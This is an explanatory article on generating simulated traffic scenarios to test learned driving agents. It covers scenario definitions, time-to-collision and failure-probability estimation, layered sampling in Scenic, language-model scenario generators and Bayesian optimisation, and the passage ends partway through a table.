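# Scenario generation for testing learned driving agents

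## What is a driving scenario, and why generate one?

In scenario-based testing of automated vehicles, engineers write a description of a traffic situation, called a scenario. They run the vehicle's driving software through it, usually in a simulator, and check the result against a safety requirement. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, uses a common definition in which a scene is a snapshot of the road and everything on it, and a scenario is the way one scene develops into the next over time. Testers once relied mainly on miles driven on public roads. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dates the move towards scenario-based testing to 2017.

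A learned driving agent is a program that gets some or all of its driving behaviour from a trained neural network. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two common designs, modular systems, which split the work into sensing, perception, planning and control, and end-to-end systems, which turn sensor input directly into driving commands. Either design can include learned networks.

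### A cut-in, from description to test

Suppose that an automated vehicle is driving on a motorway and a slower car from the next lane moves in just ahead of it. This is a cut-in. The automated vehicle is the ego vehicle, and the software that drives it is the system under test. Four numbers describe a simple version of the event (the values are illustrative):

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
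|---|---|---|
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 2 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Relative speed (how much faster the ego vehicle is) | 0 to 15 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Cut-in time (how long the lane change takes) | 1 to 6 s | 2 s |
| Road friction coefficient | 0.1 (ice) to 0.9 (dry asphalt) | 0.4 |

The middle column is a logical scenario, a type of situation with a range for each parameter. Fixing every parameter gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. Both terms come from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). The paper also defines a level above these, the functional scenario, which describes the situation in words. In its example, a car follows a truck round a motorway curve. The logical version replaces the words with a lane width, a curve radius and two positions along the lane, and expresses "follows" as the condition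 that the truck's position is greater than the car's. A range may also have a probability distribution, and parameters may depend on each other. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a tester turns a concrete scenario into a test case by adding pass/fail criteria.

These levels are used in practice. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system. The same paper calls the word "concrete" ambiguous, since it can refer to fixed attributes or to fully fixed trajectories. Here it refers to fixed attributes. The table specifies how the cut-in begins and what the other car does, while the system under test determines the ego vehicle's path.

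Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario never captures everything in its verbal description, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. The cut-in above, for example, leaves out low sun and a third car. A tester cannot find a failure that depends on glare, however thoroughly they search those four ranges.

The tester also has to set the limits of each range, which depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as kinds of road, weather and times of day. If the ODD excludes ice, the friction range should stop well above 0.1. An ODD can shrink after launch. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Zhang and colleagues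 know of no method that defines an ODD completely, so testers may disagree on whether a crash exposes a flaw in the system or happened in a situation that the system was never meant to handle.

### Running the scenario

A simulation is closed loop if the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. If the agent brakes in the cut-in, the gap at the next time step is larger, and its next sensor input reflects that. In an open-loop test, the agent receives a recorded scene and the tester compares its proposed path with what the human driver did, while the recording continues unchanged. Open-loop tests need few resources, but the vehicle never follows the proposed path, so the consequences of a small steering error never appear. Testing whether the agent collides with other traffic therefore requires a closed loop.

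Three kinds of simulator are common in this field. CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator from 2017, renders three-dimensional streets and produces camera and lidar data for the agent. HighwayEnv, which Edouard Leurent released in 2018, is fast because it leaves out the images and reduces driving to simple vehicle shapes moving on a road plan. Log-based simulators start from a recorded traffic scene and let the ego vehicle depart from the recording.

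The weak point of driving simulators is how other road users behave. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular platforms such as CARLA typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded paths. Replay can produce collisions that would not happen on a real road. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the replayed car behind it keeps to its old path and drives into it.

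### Failure and time to collision

A failure is a run that violates the stated safety requirement, usually by a collision. Time to collision (TTC) measures how close a run comes to one. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. For two cars in one lane it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so the concrete scenario in the table starts at

TTC = 20 m ÷ 8 m/s = 2.5 s.

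If the ego vehicle is no faster than the car ahead, the two never meet and the TTC is infinite. Testers often record the minimum TTC over a whole run. Unlike a record of crash or no crash, it distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful drive, so a search program can use it to move toward more dangerous scenarios.

However, TTC doesn't account for braking or friction, so two runs that start with the same TTC can end differently. Suppose the ego vehicle holds its speed for one second, shrinking the gap to 12 m, and then brakes as hard as the road permits while the other car keeps a steady speed. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, the maximum deceleration is about 3.9 m/s², and the ego vehicle sheds its extra 8 m/s while closing roughly 8 m of the gap, so it avoids a collision. At 0.2, it would need about 16 m, so it hits the other car while still travelling about 4 m/s faster.

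How a tester computes the measure also affects which dangers rank highest. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) measured TTC from the centre of the ego vehicle and ended each run at the crash. As a result, sideswipes reached lower TTC values than head-on or rear-end collisions, so they were frequent among the most extreme events.

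A failure mode is a set of failures that happen in the same way. In the cut-in, one mode might be the runs in which the agent brakes promptly but the road is too slippery. Another, which needs a different fix, would be the runs in which the agent detects the other car too late.

How much a failure matters also depends on how often its circumstances arise. The nominal distribution gives how often scenarios occur in ordinary operation, according to the tester's model. For the cut-in, it assigns a probability density to every combination of the four parameters. A tester can extend it to disturbances, which are uncertain inputs that the tester controls, such as sensor noise or the other driver's acceleration at each moment. The failure distribution is the nominal distribution restricted to the cases that end in failure. Both are only as accurate as the tester's model, and O'Kelly and colleagues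 accept that a failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that a tester can estimate the nominal distribution from data.

### Why learned agents are hard to test

An engineer can read a rule such as "brake fully when time to collision falls below three seconds" and work out which gaps and speeds are safe. A trained network's behaviour depends instead on many numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the vehicle will do when a car cuts in. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that mathematicians can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Testers therefore treat the system as a black box, choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

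It can also be hard to say what the agent ought to do. O'Kelly and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends on who else was at the junction and how the rules treat exceptions. They also point out that other drivers can force a crash on any vehicle, so no system can be safe in every possible scenario.

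Small changes in input can also cause failures. Zhang and colleagues describe a sudden glare that causes a camera-based detector to miss the vehicle ahead in a single frame. Usually the tracking software compensates and driving is unaffected, but at some combinations of speed and distance the missed detection can delay braking. The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs can therefore be irregular, so passing runs at gaps of 20 m and 22 m are only weak evidence that the agent would pass at 21 m.

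### Why road miles and recordings are not enough

The most direct evidence that a driverless car is safe would come from driving it. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research institute RAND, starts from the United States rate of about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. At exactly one death per 100 million miles, that takes 300 million miles; RAND's figure fits a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For other outcomes and stricter comparisons, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, RAND's full report of the same year, estimates that testing could require up to hundreds of billions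 of miles and take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

Fleets have since grown, and Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It added 50 million of those miles after the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At that pace, a fleet covers RAND's distance in under a year and a half. Clubic also reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of 50 million Waymo miles, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The evidence is therefore already informative for common outcomes, but Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. One such crash happened in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him.

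So driving that far now looks possible, despite old claims that nobody could. But engineers need the evidence before they release a new version of the software, and most of these miles could accumulate only after release. Miles driven by an earlier version, or in other cities, are weaker evidence.

Recorded driving is available earlier and costs less to reuse, but it contains few safety-critical events because they are rare in ordinary traffic. Zhou and colleagues borrow the phrase "curse of rarity" for this problem. A recording also shows only what followed from the human driver's actions. A tester has to generate a scenario to find out what would have happened if the learned agent had been driving, on a wetter road, with half the gap.

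### What it costs to try everything, or to draw at random

Running every possible scenario in a simulator is impractical. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios, which would take one machine about 317 years at one second per run. A thousand machines would finish in four months, but an eleventh parameter would multiply the work by ten, and real scenarios have far more than eleven. Corso and colleagues stress that a failure is a sequence of events over time. If the other driver can choose among five accelerations at each of 50 time steps, there are about 10³⁵ possible sequences. In the highway test by O'Kelly and colleagues, the search space had around 500 dimensions, 404 of which were weights of the network that drove the other cars.

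The alternative is direct sampling, which means drawing scenarios at random from the nominal distribution, running them and counting the failures. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) models the cut-in this way, treating the other car's motion as a random vector. The number of runs needed then depends on how rare failure is rather than on the number of parameters, and can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

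Let p be the true failure probability and N the number of independent runs. The number of failures K has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). The estimate of p is K/N, so its variance is p(1 − p)/N. The standard error is the square root of that, and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

ε = √((1 − p) / (Np)).

Solving for N gives

N = (1 − p) / (p ε²) ≈ 1 / (p ε²) for small p.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) gives the exact form, and O'Kelly and colleagues give the approximation. For a relative standard error of 10%, ε² is 0.01 and N is about 100/p. A failure probability of one in a million then takes 10⁸ runs, or a little over three years at one second each. The tester has to wait for about 100 failures, because a count of 100 has a standard error of about 10, which is 10%.

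The results of O'Kelly and colleagues fit the formula. They simulated six vehicles on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California and counted the runs in which the minimum TTC fell below a very low threshold. From 1.3 million direct samples, they estimated a probability of 12.4 in a million with a standard error of 3.1 in a million, a relative error of 25%, as expected from about 16 events. With 100,000 samples, they saw two events and estimated 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14 in a million. Reducing the relative error to 10% would have taken about eight million runs, and each run took about 15 times as long for an agent that drives from camera images. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and corrects for this by weighting, can reduce the number of runs needed.

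### Four different aims

Testers generate scenarios for at least four purposes, and a method that serves one can be useless for another. Most of these purposes can be described in the notation of Corso and colleagues. A sequence of disturbances x has a probability density p(x) under the nominal distribution, and the simulator turns x into a run f(x), which either satisfies or violates the safety requirement.

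The most modest aim, called falsification, is to find one failure, meaning any x for which f(x) violates the requirement. The search can look anywhere and stop at the first failure. A stricter version is to find the most likely failure, the violating x with the greatest p(x), which steers the search away from very improbable ones.

Finding all failure modes is harder, because a program that has found one easy way to cause a crash tends to keep using it. It may produce a thousand rear-end collisions on ice and never try a late lane change on a dry road. The method therefore needs to encourage variety, and its user needs a way to judge when no important failure modes are left to find, which is the purpose of coverage metrics.

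Other testers want to know how often the system fails, which is the total probability of all violating x under the nominal distribution. Regulators and safety engineers need this number to decide whether a system is acceptable. Testers cannot calculate it from a set of crashes, however varied, unless they also know how likely each crash was and how much was missed. *Algorithms for Validation*, a November 2026 textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, therefore treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques.

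The last aim is to train a better agent on the generated scenarios, so their difficulty has to match what the agent can handle. In a cut-in on ice with a gap of 2 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, the TTC is 0.13 seconds, and no driver, human or learned, could prevent the collision by braking. This scenario counts as a success for falsification, but it adds almost nothing to the failure probability if such cut-ins hardly ever occur. An agent that trains on it learns little, because no action it can take leads to a better result.

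## How are scenarios sampled layer by layer?

A tester could sample the cut-in's four parameters independently without causing many problems. A junction scenario has dozens of parameters, and many depend on each other. For example, pedestrians must be placed where they can walk, and snow requires cold air. Testers therefore sample the scenario in stages, starting with the road, and each stage limits the choices in the next.

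Let R be the road layout, C the conditions, U the road users, S their starting states, and B their behaviour together with any sensor disturbances. The probability of the whole scenario is then

p(R, C, U, S, B) = p(R) × p(C | R) × p(U | R, C) × p(S | R, C, U) × p(B | R, C, U, S),

where the vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution, so the layering itself assumes nothing. Assumptions enter when the tester drops a dependency, for instance by writing p(U | R) because nobody has data on how rain affects pedestrian numbers. The last factor works a little differently from the rest: behaviour unfolds during the run, so the simulator draws it step by step, and each draw can depend on what the ego vehicle has just done.

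Scenario descriptions often use a similar division. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) explains the PEGASUS project's six-layer model, which separates roads, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects such as cars and animals, the environment, and digital information. The numbered layers group information but don't set the order of sampling. For example, weather belongs to layer five, but a sampler usually has to set it before placing pedestrians, which belong to layer four.

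### One junction, drawn by hand

The table draws one concrete scenario through all the layers. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Layer | Distribution | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | Four-way junction 50%, three-way 40%, roundabout 10% | Four-way junction |
| Conditions, given the road | Dry 80%, rain 20%; friction in rain 0.4 to 0.7 | Rain, friction 0.5 |
| Road users, given road and conditions | Oncoming car waiting to turn left 30%; pedestrian crossing the side street 20% if dry, 10% in rain | Both present |
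| Starting states, given the layers above | Ego vehicle 15 to 60 m from the point where the two paths cross, at 9 to 14 m/s | 20 m, 12 m/s |
| Behaviour and sensing | Other driver turns into a gap this short 5%; detection delay in rain 0.1 to 0.6 s | Driver turns, delay 0.5 s |

The other car turns across the ego vehicle's lane, stops for the pedestrian and blocks the way. The ego vehicle travels 6 m before its software detects the car, which leaves 14 m. At a friction coefficient of 0.5 it needs about 14.7 m to stop, so it hits the car at roughly 2.6 m/s. With a detection delay of 0.4 s it would have stopped half a metre short, and on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.9 it would have stopped easily. The collision depends on the particular values drawn in nearly every layer.

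Multiplying the probabilities of the discrete choices gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00015, so this combination occurs about 1.5 times in 10,000 draws. The tester can also keep the draws from the upper layers and repeat a lower one. If the tester redraws only the delay, uniformly over its range, and keeps everything else as in the table, about 31% of repeats end in a collision.

### What independent draws get wrong

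Across all weather, a pedestrian is present in 18% of scenarios (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%). If the tester ignores the link between rain and pedestrians and draws the two independently, 3.6% of scenarios have a pedestrian in the rain, compared with 2% under the layered model. These scenarios are all possible, but the sampler produces them 1.8 times as often as it should, so a failure rate that depends on them is too high by the same factor.

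Other independent draws produce impossible scenes. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of placing 12 cars uniformly at random, which yields cars that face sideways or overlap. A tester can discard such scenes and draw again, which is called rejection. If each of the 66 pairs of cars had a 95% chance of not overlapping, and the pairs were independent, only 3.4% of scenes would pass, so each usable scene would take about 30 draws.

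Rejection has a less obvious drawback. Suppose it snows 5% of the time, is warm 40% of the time, and never snows when it is warm.

| | Independent draws | Independent draws, warm snow rejected | Snow drawn given temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in warm weather | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Snow overall | 5% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Warm weather overall | 40% | 38.8% | 40% |

Rejecting the impossible cases of snow in warm weather also reduces the overall frequency of snow by nearly two-fifths. Conditional sampling instead sets the chance of snow to zero when it is warm and to 5/60, or 8.3%, when it is cold, which keeps the overall frequencies of snow and cold weather correct. Rejection is harmless if a tester only wants to find a failure, but it can bias an estimated failure rate because each rejection rule changes the nominal distribution.

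### Writing the layers in Scenic

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios as probability distributions. Each run of a Scenic program samples one scene and passes it to a simulator. The program below adapts an example from CARLA's *Scenic* guide, in which a car brakes for an obstacle and the ego vehicle behind it has to react.

```
 1  param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
 2  param carla_map = 'Town01'
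 3  param weather = Uniform('ClearSunset', 'HardRainNoon')
 4  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
 5  behavior StopForObstacle(speed):
 6      try:
 7          do FollowLaneBehavior(speed)
 8      interrupt when withinDistanceToAnyObjs(self, 12):
 9          take SetBrakeAction(1.0)
10  lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
11  obstacle = new Trash on lane.centerline
12  lead = new Car following roadDirection from obstacle for Range(-45, -30),
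13      with behavior StopForObstacle(Range(8, 12))
14  ego = new Car following roadDirection from lead for Range(-20, -10)
15  require (distance to intersection) > 60
16  terminate when ego.speed < 0.1 and (distance to obstacle) < 35
```

Lines 1 and 2 load a road map and the matching CARLA town. Line 3 samples the weather and time of day, choosing a clear sunset or heavy rain at noon with equal probability. Line 4 loads the cars, objects and actions that CARLA supports.

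Lines 5 to 9 define a behaviour. The car follows its lane at a given speed (lines 6 and 7), but at every time step Scenic checks whether an object is within 12 m (line 8), and if so the car brakes fully (line 9).

Line 10 picks a lane at random, and line 11 places rubbish at a random point along its centre. Lines 12 and 13 place a car 30 to 45 m before the rubbish, measured along the road, and give it the braking behaviour with a speed between 8 and 12 m/s. Line 14 places the ego vehicle 10 to 20 m behind that car. The system under test drives the ego vehicle, whereas CARLA's original uses a scripted braking rule. Line 15 rejects any scene within 60 m of a junction, and line 16 ends the run once the ego vehicle has stopped near the rubbish.

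Scenic users don't have to code much of the conditional structure themselves. Fremont and colleagues made cars face along the road at their position by default, so Scenic never has to reject sideways cars. If a program places a car half a metre from the kerb, Scenic first samples the car's model, then uses its width to work out the position. Scenic also rejects overlapping objects automatically, and it narrows the space before sampling so that it rejects fewer samples.

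The tester still has to choose the weights, and they are easy to get wrong. Line 10 gives every lane the same chance of being chosen, so a lane on a short side street gets as many scenarios as one on a busy main road. If the tester leaves out line 3, CARLA's default is a uniform draw over all its weather presets, which matches no real climate. Scenic also accepts weighted choices. In one example by Fremont and colleagues, a red-light runner has weight 2, and a jaywalker and a parked car have weight 1 each. On a road with no room to park, Scenic drops the parked car, and the red-light runner's chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This conditional distribution comes from renormalising the weights, and traffic counts might give a different one.

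Requirements can also cover a whole run. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial requires the ego vehicle to enter the junction at some point, and Scenic discards any simulation in which it doesn't. Unlike a condition on the starting scene, such a requirement can bias a test, because the agent's own caution affects which runs count. If an agent stops before the junction in 40% of all runs and crashes inside it in 2% of all runs, the crash rate among the runs that Scenic keeps is 3.3%.

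### Generating the road itself

The program above uses an existing map, so the top layer varies only as much as Town01 does. Procedural generation builds new roads from parts. Schütt and colleagues cite MetaDrive, a driving simulator that can vary the first four of the six layers, whereas many other generators change only the road users. MetaDrive joins blocks such as straights, curves, junctions and roundabouts end to end, and it backtracks when a new block would overlap the existing road. Five block types give 125 possible three-block sequences, even without varying the curve radius or number of lanes.

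This kind of variety does not reflect how often each road type occurs in reality. If a generator picks blocks with equal probability, a fifth of them are roundabouts, however common roundabouts are in the city. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how to condition geometry on the type of route, using railways as the example. A railway line is described as a list of segments, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. The sampler draws the type of line first, so that high-speed lines get fewer and gentler curves. It then draws exact lengths and radii from the intervals that match the chosen classes. The same method would work for motorways and residential streets.

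### Putting probabilities on an operational design domain

Wiesbrock's September 2026 report addresses a practical obstacle to layered sampling. A Bayesian network stores a factorised distribution as tables of conditional probabilities, and for a full ODD these tables become too large to fill in or maintain. For example, splitting "rain" into "light" and "heavy" would mean revising every table that depends on rain.

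Wiesbrock's alternative starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties. The modeller adds the overall frequency of each value, which weather services and statistical offices often publish, and describes the dependencies separately. Some dependencies are logical rules, such as no snow in warm weather, and others are rough curves, such as temperature rising towards midday and falling again. Software combines the frequencies and dependencies into a full Bayesian network. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON.

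For the curve, let F(t) be the typical temperature at hour t. The software looks for a joint distribution q(T, t) that has the correct overall frequencies of temperatures and hours, and among those it picks the one that minimises

Σ q(T, t) × |T − F(t)|.

The sum runs over all combinations, and probability placed far from the curve increases it. Minimizing the sum is an optimal transport problem, for which standard algorithms exist. The solution usually follows the curve too closely, since real temperatures scatter, so the modeller can add noise that spreads probability to neighbouring classes without changing the overall frequencies.

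In the snow example, the two totals and the one forbidden combination determine the whole table. With more classes, many joint distributions fit the same totals, and the modeller selects one by choosing a curve and a noise setting. That choice matters most for rare combinations such as fog with low sun, which are often the ones a tester cares about. Wiesbrock suggests checking dependencies against data with correlation tests, but there is little data on rare combinations.

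He shows why the proportions matter with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, and another with the opposite mix measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have found it by reweighting the results to match that ratio. The same applies to a driving agent tested equally often in sun and snow.

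Reweighting works only if the classes are fine enough. Wiesbrock says to keep dividing them until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. He concedes that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic domain. His worked example is an automatic train, whose surroundings are easier to describe than a city street.

### Language models as authors

Someone still has to decide which kinds of scenario to put in the top layers. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work up to May 2025, argues that traditional generators often produce limited variety and reviews many attempts to use language models instead.

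ScenGE, described in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), starts with a short description of an ordinary scene, such as a car driving round a corner. It retrieves related material from a library of 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 pre-crash situations from the US road safety regulator NHTSA. A language model, QwQ-32B, then adds one dangerous road user and specifies its type, position and behaviour, along with the road type and traffic-light state. These values go into a prepared Scenic template, which runs in CARLA.

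A second stage adds ten background vehicles and records how they drive. An attention score picks the four that matter most to the ego vehicle and the dangerous road user. An optimiser then adjusts 60% of each one's path so that it crowds the ego vehicle or blocks its view, while a smoothness term discourages abrupt motion. In the final test, these cars follow these fixed paths, so they don't react if the ego vehicle does something unexpected.

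Liu and colleagues published the work at the AAAI conference in March 2026 and reported 31.96% more severe collision cases than earlier methods. That figure is the gap in percentage points between ScenGE's collision rate and the average of the five other methods. The team tested three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) with the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3. Each generation method produced 800 scenarios from eight basic situations. ScenGE's scenarios caused a collision 82.0% of the time, compared with 40.1% to 49.3% for four older methods and 75.1% for ChatScene, which also uses a language model to write Scenic programs. ScenGE's lead over ChatScene is 6.9 points, and ChatScene did slightly better in two of the eight situations.

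Removing the NHTSA situations lowered the collision rate only from 82.0% to 80.5%, a difference that could be due to chance with 800 scenarios and three agents. Removing the driving-test questions lowered it to 77.4%. Altering six background cars instead of four lowered it to 78.1%, perhaps because the agents drive more cautiously when traffic is obviously chaotic.

LMDrive, a stronger agent that drives from camera and lidar data with the help of a language model, was harder to disturb. It scored 87.7 out of 100 on ordinary routes, 83.7 with the dangerous road user, and 80.4 with the background cars as well. The spreads around these averages were between 2.4 and 5.5 points, so the second drop in particular may be noise. The 82% therefore depends as much on the three simple agents as on the scenarios.

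Liu and colleagues also ran two scenarios 15 times each on a closed road with a real automated vehicle. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in 73.3% of runs and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60%. This is good evidence that the two situations are dangerous for that vehicle, but it can't show that ScenGE finds real weaknesses better than an engineer would, because the test included no hand-designed scenarios for comparison.

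### Following an instruction

*AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) gives the user more control over what happens by letting them type an instruction, for example that another car should cut in and cause a rear-end collision. Gemini 2.5 Pro then drives both that car and the ego vehicle, planning accelerations ten frames at a time. A second language-model step checks each plan for rule violations and progress towards the goal, and sends bad plans back. The resulting motion is often jerky, so the language model picks up to ten key positions per vehicle, and a diffusion model trained on recorded motorway traffic redraws all the paths to pass near them.

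Jiang and colleagues compared it with their own reimplementations of two earlier methods on highD, a set of drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles. LLMscenario uses a language model to edit recorded paths directly. LD-Scene uses one to write a mathematical objective that guides a diffusion model.

| | LLMscenario | LD-Scene | AnchorDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended collision happens | 83% | 69% | 86% |
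| Scenario matches the instruction | 78% | 55% | 81% |
| Ego or attacking vehicle leaves the road | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Distance from recorded speeds and accelerations (lower is better) | 7.64 | 0.72 | 1.15 |

Redrawing the paths made the motion more realistic, but the scenarios followed the instructions slightly less closely. Before that step, 91% of scenarios had the intended collision and 85% matched the instruction, but the distance from recorded driving was 2.43.

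In this experiment, AnchorDrive also generated the ego vehicle's path, with no driving agent involved, so the 86% measures how reliably it can stage a crash between two vehicles it controls. A driving agent under test might brake early and avoid the collision, so the percentages are not comparable with ScenGE's. Jiang and colleagues also describe generation as slow, because each scenario needs many rounds of planning and checking.

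### Starting from real crashes

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, June 2026) starts from real crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's records of these crashes contain standard fields, such as road type and each vehicle's movement, and usually a written account.

Of 2,295 records, 1,911 had a readable account. Parashar and Fan then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, since MetaDrive can reproduce those movements easily. They defined 25 permissible scenario templates from the fields, and 14 of these appeared in the data. One template, with both vehicles going straight at an intersection without roadworks, accounted for 104 crashes.

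The records were grouped into 20 clusters, and one scenario was made from each. GPT-5.2 first rewrote the account to fit the simulator, then turned it into settings such as speeds and gaps, and finally adjusted those settings to bring the vehicles closer together. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their template fully, and the other three each had one wrong field. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that had not already ended in a collision.

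The system under test was the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula that sets acceleration from speed and distance, so the experiment shows that the pipeline works but provides no evidence about learned agents. The experiment also didn't compare the pipeline with another method. The four scenarios that ended in a crash before any adjustment all contained roadworks, where the formula reacted poorly to traffic cones. In one of the four, the language model had added the roadworks by mistake, so that useful find had nothing to do with the crash record.

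### Variety without frequencies

A language model can produce a situation that no engineer had put in the parameter list. It is harder to say how much variety the three systems add. ScenGE's main measures are collision rates and driving scores, and a generator could reach a high collision rate by repeating one kind of collision. Its scenarios also start from eight situations in NHTSA's crash typology. Parashar and Fan discarded 88% of the readable accounts because of the movements involved, such as vehicles reversing. Tag-based coverage measures would allow a more direct comparison of variety.

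ScenGE's fixed template enforces correct syntax and physical limits, but it can express only what its slots allow. Free-form programs can describe more, but they fail more often. A program that runs may also describe the wrong event, as three of Parashar and Fan's 20 did. Some of their source accounts contained no useful details, so GPT-5.2 wrote a plausible crash instead. Testers therefore have to check a scenario against the original record before claiming that it reproduces a real accident.

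None of the three systems says how likely its scenarios are. Crash records seem to offer frequencies, but they give the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

p(scenario | crash) = p(crash | scenario) × p(scenario) / p(crash).

Crash records show how often each situation appears among crashes. A situation can appear often because it is dangerous or because it is common, and separating the two requires data on how often vehicles encounter it without crashing. The records also reflect the crash risk of the vehicles in them, and a new agent will have its own risk in each situation.

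Wiesbrock's reweighting, applied by assigning each generated scenario to a class with a known probability, doesn't solve this, because a language model used to find dangerous scenarios doesn't produce typical members of a class. In the junction table, a four-way junction in rain with a waiting car and a pedestrian has a probability of 0.003. If a language model's versions of it crash 80% of the time, reweighting gives 2.4 crashes per 1,000 scenarios. If crashes happen only when the other driver turns into a short gap, which 5% of drivers do, the true figure is at most 0.15, so the estimate is at least 16 times too high. A tester can avoid this error by letting the language model write the structure of the Scenic program and then replacing the gaps, speeds and reactions in it with distributions from traffic data.

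## How does adaptive search find failures?

Random draws from realistic traffic distributions mostly produce uneventful drives. An adaptive search instead uses the result of each run to choose the next one. It proposes parameter values, simulates the scenario, scores how dangerous the run was, updates the proposal, and repeats. In the cut-in, if a 20 m gap led to a near miss and a 40 m gap to an easy drive, the search would move towards shorter gaps.

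Minimum time-to-collision (TTC) can serve as the danger score. Methods differ mainly in how they update the proposal distribution. The adaptive sampler of Ding and colleagues trains a normalizing flow to do this, and DiFS trains a diffusion model. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that pushes new scenarios away from each other and from earlier ones, so that few runs test near-duplicates.

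### Bayesian optimisation

When each run is slow, choosing it carefully saves time. Bayesian optimisation uses the runs so far to fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator. An acquisition function then uses the surrogate to rank candidates for the next run. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and a standard deviation for every untested scenario.

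Suppose a tester varies only the gap in the cut-in, and that a danger score of 0 means a typical run and 1 or more means a crash. Two runs have given scores of 0.6 at 20 m and −0.4 at 40 m. The Gaussian process assumes that similar gaps have similar scores. Its kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), sets how similar, where d is the difference between two gaps and ℓ is a length scale, here 10 m. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, give the formulas for the predicted mean and variance at a new gap x:

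μ(x) = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

Here y lists the observed scores, K holds the kernel values between tested gaps, and k* holds those between x and each tested gap. At 10 m, k* is (0.607, 0.011) and K⁻¹y is (0.666, −0.490), so the predicted score is 0.40. The standard deviation is 0.79.

A simple acquisition function is the probability of improvement, the chance that a candidate beats the best score so far. At 10 m, this probability is Φ((0.40 − 0.60)/0.79), or 40%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is the highest of the four candidates below, so the tester runs the 10 m scenario, which ends in a crash with a score of 1.1.

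| Gap | Prediction after two runs | Chance of beating 0.6 | Prediction after the crash at 10 m | Chance of beating 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.22 ± 0.94 | 34% | 0.98 ± 0.39 | 38% |
| 10 m | 0.40 ± 0.79 | 40% | already run | |
| 30 m | 0.11 ± 0.59 | 20% | −0.11 ± 0.54 | 1% |
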